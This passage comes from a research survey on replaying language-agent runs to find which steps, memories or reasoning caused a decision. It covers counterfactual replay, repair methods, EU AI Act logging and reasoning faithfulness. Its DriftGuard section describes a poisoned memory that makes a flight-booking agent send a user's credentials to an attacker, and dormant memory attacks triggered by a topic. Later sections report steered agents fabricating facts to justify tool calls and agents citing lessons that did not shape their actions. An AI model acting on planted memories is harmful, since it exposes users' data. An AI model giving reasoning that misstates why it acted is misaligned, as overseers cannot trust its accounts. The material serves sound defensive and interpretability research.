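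Small disagreements add up over a long text. If the two runs agreed on each token with probability 0.98, only 13% of 100-token replies would be identical. After the first difference, the contexts differ as well. The fortieth set of noise may have picked a tool's name in the original run but pick a comma in the replay, and reusing it there is hardly better than drawing fresh noise. The replay gradually becomes equivalent to one with fresh randomness, and steps without influence start to get non-zero scores again.

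Even a replay with nothing changed can come out differently. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the most likely token. It gave 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 tokens. The answers differed because the server's load varied, which changed how it grouped requests and slightly altered the arithmetic. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 answers were the same. An investigator should therefore replay the unchanged run first and not report any effect smaller than the differences between the unchanged runs.

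### Comparing what actions mean

When the situation changes, the same token may stand for a different action. Pona and colleagues describe a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The run is then replayed with a lion instead, and option 2 is now to face the animal. Inferring the noise from the recorded token always makes that token more likely in the replay, so the method leans towards predicting that the agent would face the lion, even though it chose to hide from the bear.

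Their method, abstract counterfactuals, adds a variable Y for what the action means, such as whether it is cautious:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed meaning, here "cautious", and ignore the token.
2. Use that noise to work out how likely each meaning is in the new situation.
3. Give each action its share of the probability of its meaning, in proportion to how likely the model is to choose it in the new situation.

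Suppose the model would choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, where 1 and 3 are cautious. If step 2 gives "cautious" a probability of 0.8, the options' probabilities become 0.48, 0.20 and 0.32. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works for models whose token probabilities are hidden, though taking many samples can require a lot of compute.

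In one test, the researchers altered the internal activations of GPT-2-XL, a small older model, so that biographies it had written about men would be about women. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token method and in 4% with their own method. When they changed a word in the prompts for Reddit comments, the main emotion changed in 32% of cases with the token method and in 2% with their own. When they used categories found by another language model instead of emotions, the category changed in 54% of cases with the token method and in 27% with their own.

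The low rates show that the method preserves meaning, as intended, but not that its predictions are true. If the altered model would have given the person another profession, the token method's answer could be the better one. The result also depends on the chosen categories, since sorting actions by courage would not show whether a memory made the agent dishonest.

### Repairing failed runs

Most applications of replay ignore the original randomness and test whether a change fixes the outcome. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) goes through a failed run step by step. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the system works out what would follow from each one. It identifies a step as responsible for the failure if at least one correction leads to success, and keeps the smallest such correction as the repair.

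The table shows the share of failed runs that each method repaired. Self-Refine and Self-Reflection have the model criticise its work and answer again, without locating a particular step.

| Task | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| Python programming | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| Difficult web questions | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
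| Medical web research | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

Overall, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, and its repairs usually changed little of the original step. On the programming tasks, the other methods fixed more failures but rewrote more of the code.

The comparison favours CausalFlow because its repair prompt, unlike those of the other methods, included the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the answer was removed from the prompt, the share of proposed corrections that succeeded fell from 63% to 41% on the web questions and from 65% to 59% on the medical ones, but didn't fall on the maths or programming tasks.

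Only the programming repairs were tested by running the result. On the other tasks, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. A manual check of 30 repairs on each of the two web tasks lowered their estimated repair rates to about 20% and 38%. The programming figures also contain an error, since 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 problems, not 947. In maths, the logging format that CausalFlow requires had lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only restored the original accuracy.

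Changing a step can fix a run even if that step didn't cause the failure. If an agent searched for the wrong company at step 2, correcting the search would fix the run, but so might changing a later step so that the agent notices the mistake. A run can also succeed by luck if its remaining steps involve chance. If restarting from a certain step with nothing changed succeeds 20% of the time, three attempts have a 49% chance of at least one success, so the test needs some unchanged restarts as a control.

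In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) replayed 141 failed runs of an agent answering questions about proteins. They froze the context and memory before an error, replaced false claims with checked corrections, and let the agent continue. This fixed 65 runs. Corrections worked in 49% of runs where the agent had found the right evidence but failed to connect it to the answer, and in 36% of runs where it had relied on a false fact. The researchers suggest that later steps build on the false fact and make the error worse.

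### Neutralizing one memory

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses paired replays to find memories that misdirect an agent. In its example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's credentials there. Only neutralizing this memory prevents the leak, even though another, harmless memory looks suspicious.

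They create training data as follows:

1. Save the agent's full state just before an action.
2. Have a language model rewrite one retrieved memory, removing suspect instructions and keeping harmless facts.
3. Continue the run with the original memory and with the rewritten one, from the same state and random seed.
4. Record whether the next action changed, an attack stopped, a policy violation disappeared or a failed task succeeded.
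5. Do this three times and take the majority answer for each of the four.

To compare what actions mean instead of their tokens, they convert each action into a structured record and check the tool, its arguments and the order of calls, ignoring differences in formatting.

Replaying every memory while a user waits would take too long, so the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the four answers before the agent acts. In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, this detector caught 67%, 73% and 55% of harmful memories on three benchmarks while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models they asked to rank the memories, caught 53%, 56% and 40%. Harmful memories made up about 4% of the third benchmark, so at this false-alarm rate roughly four in five flagged memories would be harmless. A false alarm does less harm than it might because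 the system rewrites flagged memories instead of deleting them.

The detector needed the agent's history to judge a memory. On one benchmark, its average precision fell from 0.61 to 0.47 without the history and to 0.39 when the researchers shuffled it. A separate test of the whole defence used attacks through memories that stay dormant until a certain topic comes up. The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 77% to 3% and raised the agent's success rate at its real task from 12% to 56%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task, while replaying each memory directly took about 20 times as long.

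The live system predicts effects without measuring them, so an investigator explaining a particular decision would still have to run the replay. Pan and colleagues also note that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. Two copies of the same malicious instruction would therefore probably be labeled harmless in the training data.

### Replacing the contents of memory

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed almost the whole memory at once. They had copies of the same language model play repeated games in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player can gain by not cooperating. They tested seven models on four games of up to 500 rounds and varied the number of past rounds the players could see from none to 80.

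In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds visible and 20.6% with 80. Other drops were small, such as Mistral-7B's in the Trust Game, from 37.8% to 34.8%.

A longer history makes the prompt longer and adds more betrayals to it, and either could explain the decline in cooperation. To separate the two, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt for the Trust Game but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so length alone can't explain the decline. It recovered less when more of the real rounds remained.

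The players saw the edited history throughout the game, so the experiment shows how much the contents of memory matter but not which round caused the loss of cooperation. The players also respond to each other, so some of the recovery may come from one player's cooperation encouraging another's. In a further test, players who saw 80 rounds of history faced players who saw two. Those with the longer history cooperated less than their partners, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B in the Trust Game.

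The models also tended to sustain cooperation better when they did not write out their reasoning. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it. Replaying such an agent without its written reasoning may therefore produce behaviour quite different from that in the original run.

### What a replay needs from the log

An ordinary log shows what happened, but a replay also has to recreate the conditions. Mahale lists twelve requirements for records of an agent's decisions. The most important for replay are these:

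| What to record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used | To restore everything before the changed step |
| Each step's full input and output, including memory reads and writes | To know what the agent had available and what the change replaces |
| The key behind each random draw | To repeat the original randomness |
| The model's token probabilities at each draw | To keep the two runs as close as possible |
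| Versions of the model, software and hardware | To separate the effect of the change from that of the machine |
| External data that a tool read, and when | To give the replay the same world |
| Which tools are safe to run again | To avoid sending a payment or an email twice |
| A fixed rule for scoring the outcome | To avoid adding a judge model's own randomness |

The key for a random draw must depend only on the run, the step and the number of the replay. If the system instead takes the next number from a generator, one extra draw in the replay shifts all the later ones. Mahale points out that such keys add no overhead if designers include them from the start, but nobody can add them to a run that has already happened. Recording token probabilities takes the most resources. A replay is still possible without them, but its estimates are less precise.

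For an agent with an external store, the simplest approach is probably to save a copy of the store at the start and log every later change, so that an investigator can rebuild its contents at any step. Logging reads also matters, because a file can influence the agent only after the agent opens it. For a recurrent network, the investigator would save the hidden vector and the simulator's state.

Tool calls are hard to replay even with a perfect log, because the changed agent may send a search query that the original never sent, and the log won't contain its results. The investigator can run the search now, though the results may have changed, or use a simulator, as Farzaneh and colleagues did. Shah's method works only with simulated tools. Mahale adds that if the replay blocks an unsafe tool call, the log must record this, because leaving out such runs can bias the estimate.

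### Explanation and logging under the EU AI Act

EU law now gives some people a right to an explanation of AI-based decisions, but it does not yet require the logs that could support one. According to Mahale, Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The logging duty in Article 12 was due to start the same day, but an amendment in July moved it to 2 December 2027 for these systems.

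A bank could probably satisfy Article 86 by describing how the system's output was used in the decision and what the main reasons were, and Mahale does not argue that the article requires anyone to identify the responsible step. But an applicant who suspects that an agent relied on someone else's file would need a more detailed record, and for about sixteen months the Act doesn't require anyone to keep one. Providers must already investigate the causes of serious incidents, though Mahale notes that the Act doesn't specify a record for them to use.

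The logging duty may not close the gap when it takes effect. Mahale reads the Act as specifying minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems and letting providers of other systems decide how much detail to log. European standards bodies are drafting a logging standard that could require more, but the draft is not public. Providers will have to keep technical documentation for ten years and logs for at least six months, so the general description of a system could outlast the record of a disputed decision by more than nine years.

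## Whether a language agent's reasoning and activations show how it uses its history

A language model agent often writes out its interpretation of the situation before it acts. This text would explain how the agent uses its history if the history influenced the action through the text. But the agent might also choose its action without relying on the text, even if the text is plausible.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) separates two standards for such text. A policy is mechanistically faithful if what it observes affects its action only through the text, and testing this requires changing the text. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker standard, which an investigator can assess from recorded text and actions alone. To apply the stricter test in the T-maze, an investigator would stop an agent at the junction after a left signal, replace its written thought with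 one from a run with a right signal, and see which way it turns.

### A file system with changing locks

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a test of this kind on a task whose state keeps changing. An agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report, and its first message lists which files are locked. It has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces the file's name but not whether it is now locked. For example, a file that started locked and has switched once is unlocked. The agent can work out a lock's current state from its history, which stays in the prompt throughout, or use a turn to check the file.

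The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before each command or skip the reasoning. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule in 15.2% of attempts without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. Removing each turn's reasoning from later prompts made little difference, so most of the benefit came from writing new reasoning. In episodes twice as long, however, keeping the old reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

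To find out whether the content mattered, the researchers took 400 saved decisions per model and put different text before the next command.

| Text before the command | Rule-breaking attempts, Qwen3-8B | Rule-breaking attempts, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| A row of dots as long as the reasoning | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% | 40% |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
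| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is large. The accurate table helped much less, although it contained every fact the agent needed. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked files less often and moved them more often, including some that the table listed as locked. Reasoning therefore seems to help the agent both work out which files are currently locked and connect that to what it may do.

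An agent's old reasoning can also mislead it. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an announcement then switched the file to locked. When the model acted without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 without them. With the notes in the prompt, reasoning again before acting reduced the errors only from 31 to 21. In all 21 cases, the same file had also switched earlier, and the agent may have confused the two announcements. In a rerun, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence reduced the errors from 26 to 13.

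### Exchanging the reasoning between two histories

The main experiment works as follows:

1. Make two copies of a saved history that differ only in whether one log file starts locked or unlocked. Nothing later in the history mentions this lock.
2. Have the model write its reasoning separately for each copy.
3. Combine each history with each piece of reasoning, and record whether the next command moves the file.

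The table shows the number of pairs in which the agent moved the file, out of 114 for Qwen3-8B and 104 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, file locked | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 18 | 9 | 31 |
| Written for the locked version | 0 | at most 2 | 0 | at most 2 |
| Written for the unlocked version | 43 | 45 | 41 | 41 |

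When given reasoning from the unlocked version, both models moved the locked file about as often as if it had been unlocked, even though their own history still listed it as locked. These pairs excluded moments when the original agent later acted on the file. Excluding these moments could have skewed the result, but a new set of pairs that included them gave a similar one. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 59 of 122 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 155 of 303.

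In a harder version, the file's lock switches once before the decision, so the value in the first message is out of date. The columns below give the current lock, and there are again 122 and 303 pairs.

| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, now locked | Qwen3-8B, now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, now unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Written for the version now locked | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
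| Written for the version now unlocked | 39 | 37 | 12 | 12 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file more often when the switch had left it locked than when it had left it unlocked, as if the switch had never happened. With its own reasoning, it moved the file more often when it was unlocked. For this model, the reasoning text works as a record of the current state. The model combines the first message with the announcement as it writes, and its command then depends on the result.

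Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B also followed the outdated value, but its reasoning mainly stopped it from moving the locked file and did not make it move the unlocked one more often. Exchanging the reasoning text changed little. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this model uses its reasoning text to keep track of a lock after a switch.

The researchers also reversed only the explicit statements about the lock in the model's reasoning. This changed whether the agent moved the file in just one pair. One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with a plan to leave it alone, which the agent followed. The command seems to depend more on the plan than on the stated facts, so someone who checks only whether those facts are correct could miss the plan's influence.

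### What the reasoning can leave out

If replacing an agent's written reasoning changes its action, then the action depends on the text, but the text may not mention everything that influenced the action. Suppose the refund agent from the section on attribution writes, "The parcel is late, so a refund is fair." Replacing this thought might well prevent the refund, even if the thought was prompted by a memory of highly rated refunds that the text does not mention.

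Even in the lock task, the history had some influence that did not pass through the written reasoning, so by the strict standard the text was not the only route. When Qwen3-8B had reasoning written for the locked version, changing the history from locked to unlocked raised the log-probability of moving the file from −29.3 to −21.8. Changing the reasoning instead raised it to −13.6. The history's separate influence was rarely strong enough to change the command.

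Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, show how text can follow from a cause it never mentions. They studied two small reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool. Linear probes could predict the choice before the models had written any reasoning. The probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

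The researchers then computed the average difference between activations followed by a tool call and activations not followed by one. Adding this difference to a model's activations, or subtracting it, reversed between 11% and 79% of choices at the highest strength, while a direction from an unrelated task reversed none.

In one example, a user asks the agent to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Normally the agent explains that it can't play music. With the altered activations, it argues that the user must want the volume tool, and sets the volume to 100. For one model and benchmark, two language models classified cases where the agent's choice had changed to a tool call, and they agreed on 58. In 53 of these, the agent's reasoning included made-up facts or intentions that supported the call, and in the other five the agent acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed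 it.

The reasoning may still have influenced the action. The researchers kept altering the activations while the model wrote, so the alteration could have affected the choice through the text. At the highest strength on one benchmark, it changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's choices from no call to a call when the model reasoned, and 29% when it didn't. Reasoning may have increased the alteration's effect, though a longer text also gave the researchers more steps at which to apply it.

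The point at which an agent makes its choice may also depend on whether it reasons first. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or abstain. When the model answered without reasoning, probes could read its decision almost perfectly from the start, with a score of 0.997. When it reasoned first, the probes did little better than a classifier based on the text until near the end, when their score rose to 0.976. The decision seems to have formed during the reasoning.

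An agent relies less on its written reasoning when it has already learned the answer in training. In one case in *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, and its final answer barely changed (similarity score 0.97). The model had presumably learned the usual answer in training. Written reasoning is therefore probably most informative when the agent has to work something out from its history, as in the lock task, where it could not have learned in training whether beta.log is locked today.

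### Stored lessons that agents barely use

An agent may also claim to follow a lesson from its memory when the lesson made no difference. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that improve by storing past experience, some of it as full records of successful runs and some as short lessons drawn from earlier runs. The researchers emptied the memories, replaced them with irrelevant ones, shuffled the records or corrupted the lessons.

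On most tasks, changing the full records lowered success considerably, while changing the lessons had little effect. Larger models showed the same pattern. One system stored only lessons, and removing them lowered its success on web tasks. But replacing them with meaningless symbols did little harm, so the presence of a block of text seems to have mattered more than its content.

Altering either kind of memory had little effect on the agent's scores on two sets of 100 general-knowledge questions. With its original memories, the agent answered 62 questions correctly on the first set and 48 on the second. With either kind altered, it answered 63 to 65 correctly on the first and 43 to 47 on the second.

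These tests measured only success, so they would miss a lesson that changed how an agent completed a task without changing the result. The lessons did affect some runs. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks on which agents succeeded without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, they attributed 62% to 79% of these failures to lessons that distracted the agent from its goal. Some of the differences between runs with and without lessons may be due to chance, because the agents sampled their actions. The researchers did not compare the lessons' effects with the reasons the agents gave, but their results show why an agent's mention of a stored lesson is weak evidence that the agent used it.

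### Signals that an agent needs its memory

Activations might show what an agent needs from its history even if the agent writes nothing about this. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, looked for signs that an agent needed to compress old context or recall evidence that had left the context. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs on 600 questions. A language model marked the points where it judged that the agent needed to do either. Its judgements may differ from what the agent would have chosen to do.

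For each point, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B the context available before the next action and saved its activations at the last token. They trained separate linear probes for compression and recall without changing the model. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, keeping all points from the same question in the same set, and repeated this with five different splits.

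The probes scored 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that used only the context's length and the number of turns scored 0.751 and 0.552. The activations added a lot for recall but a moderate amount for compression, which length already predicts fairly well. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe.

Scores for compression rose with depth, from 0.757 at the fourth of the model's 32 blocks to 0.831 at the final state. Recall scored highest at block 16, at 0.780. The difference between that score and the one at the final state was much smaller than the variation between splits, so the exact location of the peak is unreliable.

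The researchers then cut the history and restored parts of it, keeping the labels the same. This comparison used a slightly different probe, so the scores for the full history differ a little from those above.

| Text given to the model | Share of full length | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100% | 0.829 | 0.780 |
| Instructions and task only | 8.8% | 0.604 | 0.717 |
| Plus the two latest exchanges | 26.0% | 0.776 | 0.761 |
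| Plus three older exchanges chosen at random | 47.2% | 0.793 | 0.752 |
| Plus three older exchanges similar to the latest | 52.3% | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| Plus five older exchanges similar to the latest | 66.2% | 0.832 | 0.769 |

Recent exchanges preserved most of both signals, and restoring five older ones brought compression back to its original level. But three exchanges chosen at random did almost as well as three chosen for similarity, so some of the gain may come from having more history. The recall probe scored 0.717 even with no exchanges, so much of its score may reflect which tasks tend to need recall rather than what happened in a particular run.

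Wang and colleagues describe their findings as predictive, not causal. They did not alter the signals to see whether an agent's memory decisions changed. They also built a system that compresses the history when at least three of five probes indicate that it should. On 260 tasks, it cut tokens by 73%, while the average score fell only from 69.9 to 69.4. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed those tasks, while the probes still ran on Qwen3.5-9B. The signal is useful for managing memory, but in this system it can't explain the acting model's decisions because it comes from a different model.

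### When the text and the activations disagree

If Qwen3-8B's reasoning in the lock task describes a file as locked but a probe on its activations indicates that the file is unlocked, the reasoning would usually predict the model's next command better than the probe. Probes on this model scored 0.83 to 0.97 when the last value written in the history was current, but only 0.47 to 0.69 when a switch had made that value outdated, which is when an investigator would most need them.

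A probe's accuracy also depends on when it is applied. In the tool-calling experiments, a probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction matched the agent's choice almost perfectly. When the two predictions differed, the early one was therefore nearly always wrong about the action, though it could still reflect a tendency that the agent overcame.

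An agent's answers to direct questions about its history do not establish whether it uses that history when it acts, either. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked, without letting it reason, its answers scored 0.99 for current values and 0.28 for outdated ones. But in 106 of the 112 cases where it broke the rule on a log file without reasoning, the last written value was "locked" and still current. The agent could probably have said correctly that those files were locked, but it tried to move or delete them anyway.

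To test whether the answer and the action used the same information, the researchers copied activations from a run with a locked file into a run with an unlocked one. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, copying activations across the history, except at the word indicating whether the file was locked, transferred 57% of the difference in the move's log-probability. The same kind of copying transferred at most 19% of the difference in the answer, which depended mainly on activations at the words of the question.

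An accurate probe can also give the wrong direction for an intervention. One probe detected the lock from Qwen3-8B's activations with a score of at least 0.98, but changing the activations along the probe's direction transferred at most 2% of the effect on the answer. Changing them along a direction computed from the average difference between locked and unlocked versions transferred most of the effect.

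Activations can still reveal influences that the agent's written reasoning leaves out. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the decision to a direction in the activations that carries over between tools and types of request. The scaffold's text creates a general tendency to call a tool, and the content of a request can suppress that tendency. An agent explaining a single call might never mention it.

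When an agent's written reasoning and activations suggest different uses of its history, an investigator can change each one separately and rerun the decision. If the action changes with the written reasoning, the investigator can then change the earlier message or memory that the activations point to and have the agent write its reasoning again. This would show whether that message or memory influenced the action through the reasoning.
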